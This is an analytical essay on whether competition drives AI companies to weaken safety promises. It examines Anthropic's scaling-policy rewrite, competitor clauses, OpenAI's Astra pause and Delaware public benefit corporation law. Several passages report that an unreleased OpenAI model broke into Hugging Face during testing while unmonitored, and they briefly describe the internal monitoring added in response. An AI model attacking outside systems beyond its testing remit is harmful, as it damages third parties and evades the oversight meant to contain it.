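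A similar argument followed in July 2026, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models …* (2026), Calvin and the Midas Project's founder said the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest danger level. In August, OpenAI gave that rating to Astra, which it said had played no part in the attack.

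### Scores, competitive position and timing

None of these audits compares scores with a company's market share, its lead over rivals or the dates of rivals' releases. The White House study comes closest. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74% and other companies 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%.

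These two patterns are nearly the same, because all six forum members were among the seven companies that signed in July 2023. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. The early signatories may therefore have done better only because most of them were leading developers.

The leading developers also earn the best grades in the AI Safety Index, although one might expect the companies competing hardest to score worst if competition simply weakened promises. These companies have more staff to write and publish safety documents, and the White House commitments fit their business better than that of a company that mainly uses other firms' models. Shleifer argues that richer companies can afford better conduct, which would also explain the grades. A ranking of companies at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

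A better test would track whether each company's conduct worsened as rivals caught up. The index's four editions are too few for this, and they are hard to compare because the companies and indicators changed. The Midas Project's cases have precise dates. Those involving OpenAI and Google date from February 2026, as does Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment. Nolan described GPT-5.3-Codex as part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding. A race could produce such a cluster, but so could closer scrutiny, because California's law had just given watchdogs a new reason to compare releases with frameworks.

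The clearest link to competition is the competitor clause, which the index's experts described as common in developers' frameworks. Companies that write such clauses evidently expect competition to make their promises harder to keep. The clauses do not prove that any company has yet lowered a safeguard because a rival did.

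## Cases of AI companies dropping or keeping costly promises

Audit grades rarely show why a company weakened a promise. Individual cases are better evidence of motive, because a company that changes a promise usually publishes the new wording and a reason. If the company cites pressure from rivals, readers can better judge whether that reason is sincere by checking what the old promise already allowed, what else had changed by then, and how the company treated its other promises under the same pressure.

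### Anthropic's commitment to pause

One set of safeguards in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, called ASL-3, protected against misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and against theft of model weights by attackers without a government's backing. In version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic explained what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready:

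1. It would use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some responses or moving the weights to an isolated network.
2. If those measures were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights.
3. It would not train any model that was equally or more capable. If a model in training reached that level, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

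A footnote in version 2.2 also allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds "without implementing measures equivalent to the Required Safeguards", and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the existing danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and make a case to the U.S. government for regulation.

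Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, reversed the default. Anthropic separated the safeguards it planned to implement regardless of what other companies did from more ambitious ones it recommended for the whole industry. It wrote of the second group, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, defined for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

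| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can strongly argue that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
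| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic makes no promise about delaying in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation where a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage. The first promise also fits the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

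The rewrite weakened promises about future models but, according to GovAI, did not lower any protection already in place. Anthropic also added regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a public list of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But any company is free to pause, so this clarification does not replace the old promise.

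Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded in the same passage that this situation had "not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would later be too great a disadvantage, before it had paused and lost ground to a rival.

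Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement:

- Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Even an extensive laboratory trial on biological risks produced ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.
- American politics had shifted toward economic growth and competitiveness, and away from safety rules.
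- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organization RAND had judged its top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

The last of these is only partly about competition. A developer with no rivals could not meet an impossible standard either, but it could wait until the standard became possible to meet.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's own models were nearing the limits in its policy, which would have given it a reason to move those limits even without a close rival. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had brought the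 risk from models with misaligned goals down to an acceptable level. The next threshold would have required security against state-backed thieves. Version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with a single higher one and turned the strictest requirements into recommendations.

The GovAI researchers disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the footnote, or dropped it openly. They thought using the footnote would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They considered dropping the promise openly the best option.

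They still objected that a report that risks are unacceptably high would alarm the public and governments less than a pause would. They also argued that Anthropic had let people believe the pause commitment was binding, despite the footnote, and that other developers, many of which had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might copy the retreat without adding new reports. If the real problem was collective action, they said, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

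Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute made a stronger version of the last objection in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, arguing that AI companies had spent years stalling broad regulation, so "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". If Tegmark is right, developers bear responsibility for the competition they face. His argument applies more to the industry than to any one company, since a developer that had supported strict rules might still have faced a race.

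### How competitor clauses spread

Anthropic gradually widened the conditions under which it could loosen its policy's restrictions. The first version, from 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", according to GovAI, such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version extended the exception to cases where any developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic stopped requiring evidence of a rival's misconduct. It now has no duty to delay unless it has strong evidence that rivals are careful or far behind.

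OpenAI added its competitor clause on April 15, 2025. Before then, Fortune (2025) reported, the company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The new framework allowed it to release models with "High" capabilities if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. This part of the change was smaller than it sounds, because the old framework also scored the risk that remained after safeguards.

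The competitor clause was a bigger change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies it when another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it:

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
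- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI said it included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition sets a limit, but that limit depends on the least careful company. Suppose three developers with OpenAI's clause have safeguards worth 10 on some scale, and a fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 4. Each of the three could drop to just above 4 and still meet the last condition. The first condition might prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. Anthropic's old footnote did not require the company to remain safer than the rival, though it did include the promise to seek regulation.

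Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, among other factors. The framework does not require a separate public announcement when this factor changes a decision. Outsiders who watch only for formal use of the clause could therefore miss a case in which OpenAI accepted weaker safeguards because of a rival's conduct.

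Fortune reported immediate criticism of the clause, including from Tegmark. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the whole document was not much of a commitment, partly because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

Google DeepMind had adopted similar language two months earlier. Its first framework, from 2024, said it might pause development or deployment if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2025 it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and added that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't require a rival to release a dangerous model first, or Google to announce that it is relaxing a safeguard.

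Meta's 2025 framework had a similar effect because its definition covered only models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same damage, Meta could argue that its own model did not meet the definition.

Companies might copy each other's clauses because they all face the same competition, or because a clause is an easy precaution that becomes less embarrassing once others have one. The best evidence so far of how OpenAI behaves when its safeguards conflict with its market position comes from Astra, the first model it rated Critical.

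### OpenAI's pause over Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra and delayed its wider release after finding that the model was much better at cybersecurity tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI cited both events in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* as reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

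OpenAI lost two weeks of training to the pause and also put its largest training run on hold, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for training its most capable models. This monitoring checks a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It uses considerable computing power.

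OpenAI's framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, not only before its release. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and said the model needed stronger safeguards. The company therefore kept an expensive promise and did not use the competitor clause to avoid the expense.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to act. A developer whose models break into other companies' systems risks lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitoring had not covered the model that attacked Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Some of the new spending therefore corrected an embarrassing failure. The case is good evidence that a frontier developer can slow down briefly on its own, but weaker evidence that a written promise made OpenAI do so.

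That August, OpenAI was still planning to update its rules after concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical level. In its April 2025 framework, it had expected to make the update before any model reached that level. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team, called the preparedness team, in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

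OpenAI seems to have kept its place at the frontier despite the delay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary from late October 2026, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz called Astra impressive and judged that Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI and others in the third quarter. This is evidence against the claim that any developer that slows down alone will fall behind. But a pause of about two weeks to install new monitoring sets a developer back much less than the open-ended pause Anthropic had promised, which could have lasted until someone invented a missing safeguard.

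### Google's pledge on weapons

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list of applications that its AI principles had ruled out since 2018. The list included weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The new principles instead call for human oversight and due diligence to keep Google's work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". A military contract can meet that standard, since international law permits many weapons.

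Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, explained the change in a company blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Their argument was about rivalry between countries, and they did not claim that Google would lose its position to another American developer if it kept refusing to work on weapons.

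Competition between companies may still have contributed. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to American defense agencies that November. Google's refusal was therefore becoming less effective at keeping advanced AI out of weapons, and Google was giving up money that rivals could earn. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

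But $200 million was less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which reached about $350 billion in 2024, so Google could easily have survived without the contract. Ordinary commercial interest explains the change at least as well as competitive necessity does, particularly since defense agencies also buy cloud computing.

Politics had changed too, with a new administration that had taken office two weeks earlier and favored American dominance in AI over restrictions on it. Attitudes to defense work had also softened since 2018, partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Some people at Google may have come to believe that refusing to help democratic governments was wrong. These explanations can all be true, and Google's brief public account gives no way to tell how much each one mattered.

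### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic kept a promise about military use when the Pentagon, one of its customers, wanted it removed. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

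Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, Axios reported. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics argued that its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. The argument that someone else will do it anyway was at least partly correct here, because Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced AI off the Pentagon's networks. The refusal may still have drawn attention to the terms of OpenAI's deal.

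The refusal also benefited Anthropic, whose app rose to the top of the download chart in Apple's App Store in the following days. This fits the pattern in other industries, where competition rewards responsible conduct that customers can see. But a download ranking is weak evidence of revenue, because many people download free apps without paying, and a surge that follows news coverage may fade within weeks. There is also no sign that Anthropic could have predicted the public's response.

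*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. The company warned that customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies have legal reasons to list even remote risks in a share prospectus, so the warning does not show that such losses had occurred.

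Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal district court largely agreed, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation. Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that request was pending when the company published its prospectus in late October.

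Anthropic proved able to afford the dispute. Mowshowitz put its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, and its cash at $131 billion. This growth supports Shleifer's view that prosperous companies can afford better conduct. It also makes the refusal weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if keeping a promise threatened its survival. But when Anthropic refused in February, it did not yet have that revenue and could not be sure how far the government would go.

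### Two promises in the same week

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and refused the Pentagon's demand at almost the same time. The company had the same leaders, competitors and investors in both cases, so differences between the promises may explain why it kept only one.

Anthropic justified dropping the pause commitment by arguing that what matters is the total risk from all developers. By that reasoning, refusing the Pentagon would have been largely pointless once OpenAI was ready to step in, but Anthropic refused anyway. It therefore does not treat a competitor's willingness to take its place as enough reason to abandon every promise.

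One possible explanation is that refusing the Pentagon meant losing one large customer and provoking a government, whereas a long pause would have put Anthropic's whole business at risk. Another is that the two choices involve different kinds of responsibility. A company whose model helps select someone to kill has contributed directly to that death, and many people think this is wrong even if another company would have helped instead. By contrast, a developer that trains a risky model in a race adds to a danger that several companies share.

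Visibility may also have mattered. The public could easily understand a refusal to build autonomous weapons, and Anthropic's customers did not have to give anything up. A pause would have left customers with an older model for a reason that depended on technical tests. The experiments on the replacement excuse are consistent with this, since people were less likely to use the excuse when a clear norm condemned the act. All these explanations fit the facts, and two promises at one company are too few to distinguish between them.

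### Access for outside evaluators

Competition can also encourage companies to copy each other's better practices, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". In one plausible precedent, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version in 2023.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its own employees' access. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

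A month later, on November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. OpenAI's rules cover on-site work, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and disputes. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

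The order of events and the resemblance between the two programs are consistent with OpenAI copying Anthropic. But OpenAI probably needed more than a month to negotiate with four organizations, so it may have started before Anthropic's announcement. It also had a strong reason of its own to seek outside confirmation of its safety, because its own assurances were less credible after one of its models, while unmonitored, attacked another company. And both companies faced growing interest from regulators.

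Anthropic's earlier long-term plans explain its October arrangement at least as well as competition does. In February it had promised to work toward outside review of its risk reports by reviewers with no financial interest in the company. At that time it required such a review only when a report was heavily redacted and covered a highly capable model, so the October arrangement went further.

A developer that gives outsiders access loses some secrecy and risks embarrassment, but the access does not delay a model or make it less useful, and it may help win over cautious customers and investors. Rivals can therefore copy the practice without falling behind. If these programs are an example of a race to the top, they show that such a race can spread a safeguard that requires relatively little sacrifice, but they are not evidence that it could spread a pause.

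### Calls to slow down together

In 2026, Anthropic also called for a coordinated slowdown but maintained that it would not slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators by itself, but it thought the other measures discussed under the name "Pacing the Frontier" would work only if the whole industry took part.

This position is coherent because a firm in the two-firm example could sincerely want a rule that binds both firms and still refuse to keep the safeguard alone. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its revised policy, which recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers and that countries harmonize their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

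However, a company that expects others to refuse can also call for everyone to slow down without losing any time, and the call can improve its reputation. One sign of sincerity would be spending money or using political influence to make an agreement more likely. Another would be accepting terms that hurt the company more than its rivals, such as a slowdown that began when it was in the lead. In its appendix, Anthropic does promise to delay while it has a clear lead, but only for models that exceed a very high threshold, and only while it believes the lead is significant.

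Its message to investors suggests otherwise. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan centers on using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also thought the prospectus played down the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is written for investors, so it may understate a commitment that would worry them. But joining a slowdown would require Anthropic to hold back the work on which it has told investors its success depends.

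### Are rivals a reason or an excuse?

A footnote in an older version of Anthropic's policy (version 2.2) already allowed the company to lower its safeguards, and say so publicly, if a rival crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic instead removed the commitment before any such rival appeared. Competition must therefore have combined with something else, such as the difficulty of measuring thresholds, the cost of future safeguards, or a wish to avoid having to accuse a rival and admit to adding risk.

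Anthropic has also loosened rules without mentioning rivals. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said that a tight deadline led to rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with extensive access to model weights, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It said that such insiders added little to the particular risks that ASL-3 addressed.

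Both explanations may be correct, but in each case a company relaxed a requirement around the time it was struggling to meet it or would soon have to. A company without competitors could do the same, because safeguards would still require money and staff time. Competition may have made the deadlines harder to meet by speeding up development, but Anthropic's explanations do not establish this.

Companies made some revisions because their views of risk changed. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in its April 2025 framework, arguing that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that society needed broader solutions to it. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its main categories in version 3.0 without giving a reason, although GovAI suggested that the company may have come to think they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A company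 that learns more about a danger should sometimes lower its safeguards. But a changed view of risk cannot explain why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, since it continued to warn that AI could cause a catastrophe.

The political explanation is harder to separate from competition. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all made their main changes in the thirteen months after the Trump administration took office in January 2025. Competition between developers intensified over the same period, so the timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Political climate and competition also reinforce each other, because a developer that expects regulation can pause in the hope that rivals will soon have to do the same, whereas one that expects none may have to stay paused indefinitely. Anthropic listed the political climate among its reasons.

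Anthropic resisted direct political pressure in its dispute with the Pentagon, which makes it somewhat less likely that the company dropped its pause commitment simply to please the administration. The absence of regulation probably mattered more, since it left Anthropic with no assurance that rivals would also have to pause.

The evidence that competition led a company to drop a promise is strongest for Anthropic's pause commitment. Keeping the promise would have hurt Anthropic much more in a race than outside one, Anthropic gave rivals as its main reason for the change, and under the new wording its willingness to delay depends on its lead and on rivals' safeguards. Even so, Anthropic acted on a loss it expected rather than one it had already suffered, and the timing may have been determined by how close it was to its own thresholds.

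The argument that competition makes companies drop promises is weakest for Google's weapons pledge, which Google could have afforded to keep. Commercial opportunity and changed politics are enough to explain why Google dropped it. Astra and the Pentagon dispute show that competition does not always force companies to abandon promises that put them at a disadvantage. In both cases, a developer made a substantial sacrifice while rivals were close behind or ready to take its place, though neither developer had to accept a lasting loss of its position at the frontier.

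## What public benefit corporation status changes in law

Anthropic and OpenAI, which both made sacrifices in 2026, are Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). Whether this legal form contributed to those sacrifices depends partly on what it requires of directors and who can enforce those requirements. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* covers this in eight short sections, 361 to 368. The table compares a PBC with an ordinary Delaware corporation.

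| | Ordinary corporation | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| **Daily decisions** | Directors pursue long-term value for shareholders and may help others as a means to it | Directors balance shareholders' finances, the interests of people the company affects, and the benefit named in its charter |
| **Sale of the company** | Directors seek the best price reasonably available | Directors weigh the price against the other two interests |
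| **Who can sue** | Any shareholder, under the usual rules | For a failure to balance, only holders of 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less |
| **Reporting** | No duty to report on benefits to the public | A statement to shareholders at least every two years, which the company need not publish |
| **Exit** | A majority of the voting power can approve becoming a PBC | A majority of the voting power can approve becoming an ordinary corporation |

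### What directors of an ordinary corporation owe

The best-known case on this question is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919). In 1916 the Ford Motor Company had a large surplus, but Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends and planned to spend the money on a new plant and cheaper cars. He said he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of industry. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the shares, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered a dividend of about $19 million, ruling that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". But the judges refused to stop the new plant because they were not business experts.

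Ford probably lost the argument over dividends because he was open about his motives. If he had said that cheaper cars would raise profits later, the court would have had much less reason to overrule him.

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about Delaware companies, took a similar view of Craigslist in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The website charged for very few of its classified ads, and its two controlling shareholders regarded it as a community service. They adopted a poison pill to stop eBay, which owned about 28% of the shares, from ever taking over and changing that culture. The court struck the pill down because directors of a for-profit corporation must act "to promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders". It did not order Craigslist to charge for more of its ads.

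Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, restated the rule that directors of ordinary corporations must try to maximize the company's long-term value for its stockholders, and may consider other groups only as a means to that end. In practice, the business judgment rule gives directors wide freedom as long as they don't announce, as Ford did, that they are pursuing another goal.

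### The duty to balance three interests

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The statute defines this broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on any group or interest other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Under section 365(a), directors "shall" balance that benefit with the other two interests in the table. Because this is mandatory, Anthropic's statement to investors that it is "required to balance" the three is more accurate than the earlier description of the form as one that "allows" this.

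The statute does not fix how much weight directors must give to harm suffered by outsiders. Suppose a one-month delay would cost a developer $5 billion and make it less likely that criminals could misuse its new model. The board would have balanced the interests if it delayed the model, but also if it considered the danger, judged it to be small and released the model on time. *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a guide for lawyers (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020), points out that the public benefit has no priority over the other interests.

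They also recommend that a company name a benefit more specific than the general duty to behave responsibly, so that it is easier to tell whether directors are doing their job. One of their examples is a company whose purpose is to provide schoolchildren with nutritious meals. Its shareholders can find out how many meals it served. Anthropic's purpose, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's sake, is much harder to check. Pausing development could serve that purpose, but so could continuing, if Anthropic was right that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace.

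### How the statute protects directors

Section 365(b) treats a director as having fulfilled all fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if a balancing decision meets three conditions:

- The director was informed. Under general Delaware law, this means gathering the important information that is reasonably available.
- The director was disinterested, with no personal conflict over the outcome.
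- The decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook compared this to the legal test for waste, which a decision fails only if the company gets essentially nothing in return.

Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest unless it would at an ordinary corporation. Directors of AI companies may hold very valuable shares, and a director whose wealth depends mainly on the share price can vote to release a model early and still count as disinterested.

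Directors also face little risk of paying damages. Delaware companies can exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. For the purposes of this exemption, section 365(c) treats a failure to balance interests as neither bad faith nor disloyalty if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo conclude that shareholders who challenge a disinterested board can seek a court order but not money. The original 2013 law, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, gave this protection only to companies that wrote it into their charters, but the 2020 amendments made it automatic.

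The statute gives people outside the company even less power to enforce its mission. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. If criminals used a PBC's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue the directors for neglecting the company's mission. It could still sue the company for negligence, as it could an ordinary corporation. The statute also does not assign a state official to enforce the mission, whereas attorneys general can enforce the missions of charities.

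### Selling the company

In 1985 the cosmetics company Revlon was trying to escape a hostile bidder. Its directors favored another buyer, partly because that buyer had promised to support the price of notes Revlon had issued to investors. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986) that once the company was for sale, the directors had to get the best price for stockholders and could not favor a buyer for the sake of the noteholders.

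Twitter's directors faced this kind of pressure in 2022. They adopted a poison pill against Elon Musk, then agreed within two weeks to sell him the company for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. When technology stocks fell and Musk tried to withdraw, they sued to make him complete the purchase. By then his price was far more than shareholders could expect from anyone else.

Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, may go slightly too far in saying that Twitter's directors could not lawfully have refused the bid. Delaware courts have let ordinary boards reject a high bid when the directors reasonably believed that the company's own plans were worth more in the long run. But Twitter's directors would have needed a reason like that, based on shareholders' financial interests. A PBC's directors could have refused for the public's benefit, though the law would have protected them equally well if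 they had considered the public and accepted the bid anyway.

No Delaware ruling supported this reading of the PBC form until July 29, 2026. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) describe Cook's opinion in *Drakes Landing* as the first to address the fiduciary duties of a PBC's directors. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students in the United States. To comply with the terms of its debts, MPower needed a cash balance of $17 million by January 31, 2025. Two investment funds that were already lenders and shareholders offered $20 million in return for the right to convert about $109 million of debt into stock at $2.04 a share, a price they later raised to $2.25. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021.

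The deal would increase the funds' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and cut the other shareholders' combined stake from 74.5% to 15%. Shareholders who together owned more than half of the company objected and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without holding a vote, and some of the shareholders sued.

Cook ruled that the duty to get the best price does not bind a PBC's directors, because it contradicts their duty to balance. He left open whether a court could still review directors' balancing to see if it fell outside a "range of reasonableness", a test he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny". He did not need to decide this because the plaintiffs had failed to overcome the protection in section 365(b). The plaintiffs accepted that the three directors were disinterested, and alleged only that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal.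 In Cook's view, that concerned only one of the three interests that a PBC's directors must inform themselves about.

In a later brief, the plaintiffs also argued that the committee had not balanced anything, since no record showed that it had. Cook rejected this argument because it came too late and because the plaintiffs had to supply facts to support it. The directors therefore won without having to show that they had considered the students.

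A trial court made this decision about an emergency loan to a small company, and the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree. Still, in the only test of the balancing duty so far, the court protected directors from shareholders who wanted a better price, and it did not establish whether the directors had served the mission. The protection also extends beyond directors. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains that if the directors satisfied their duties, there was no breach for the two funds to have assisted. An investor who pressed an AI company's directors to put growth ahead of the mission could benefit from the same reasoning.

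Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. This is sensible legal advice. Preparing the record may sometimes make directors think harder, but the record could also become a routine paragraph that lawyers add to every decision.

### The statement to shareholders

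A PBC must give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Section 366 requires the statement to include the board's objectives, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success.

The board sets both the goals and how to measure them, as chemical companies did under Responsible Care. An AI developer could measure itself by the number of safety papers it publishes, then report steady progress while testing its models less thoroughly. Experts quoted by the Associated Press said that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide freedom in how it measures its benefit to society.

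A PBC does not have to publish the statement, although a listed company with many shareholders could hardly keep it secret. A company's charter or bylaws can impose stricter rules, including annual reports, publication, or certification by an outside body. Certification would be the most valuable of these for a frontier developer, because outsiders may be unable to tell whether a report is true.

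### Who can sue, and what they would want

Under section 367, shareholders can sue over a failure to balance only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the PBC's shares. If the PBC is listed, they need only $2 million of stock when that is less than 2%, as it is for any company worth more than $100 million.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, reported. If the company is worth about $1.5 trillion, the two thresholds are:

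- 2% × $1.5 trillion = $30 billion of stock
- $2 million ÷ $83, the offer price, = about 24,100 shares

Going public therefore made the required stake about 15,000 times smaller. Only a few very large investors could have sued before the listing. Now 241 people with 100 shares each could sue together, if the share price was at least $83 on the day they filed. OpenAI Group had no listed shares in mid-November, so the 2% rule still applied there. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation own far more than 2%, but most employees with stock do not.

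The original law allowed shareholders above the threshold to bring a derivative suit, meaning one on the company's behalf, to enforce the balancing duty. The 2020 amendments closed a possible way around the threshold by barring shareholders below it from bringing any kind of suit to enforce that duty. Plaintiffs in a derivative suit must also have owned shares at the time of the decision they are challenging, so an advocacy group that wants to keep this option has to buy shares before such a decision is made.

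Shareholders who want more profit have a more obvious reason to sue than those who want more safety. Suppose a holder of $2 million of stock wins an order that delays a dangerous model, and the share price falls by 5%. The holder loses $100,000 plus legal fees, while most of the benefit goes to other people. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* similarly argues that shareholders would presumably not sue the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for allowing an unsafe but profitable strategy.

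The MPower case fits this prediction. Its plaintiffs included the Educational Testing Service, a nonprofit with an interest in international students, but their complaint was about the price of the shares, not the company's mission. One case is weak evidence, and the plaintiffs had lost a lot of money.

Some shareholders might nevertheless sue for more safety. A $2 million stake is expensive for an advocacy group, but some could afford it, and they could sell the shares afterward. A pension fund might have a financial motive, because a disaster caused by one AI company could damage the fund's other investments. If the fund held $2 million in Anthropic and $50 billion in other companies, it would gain from a safeguard that halved the value of its Anthropic shares, as long as the safeguard raised the expected value of its other holdings by more than 0.002%.

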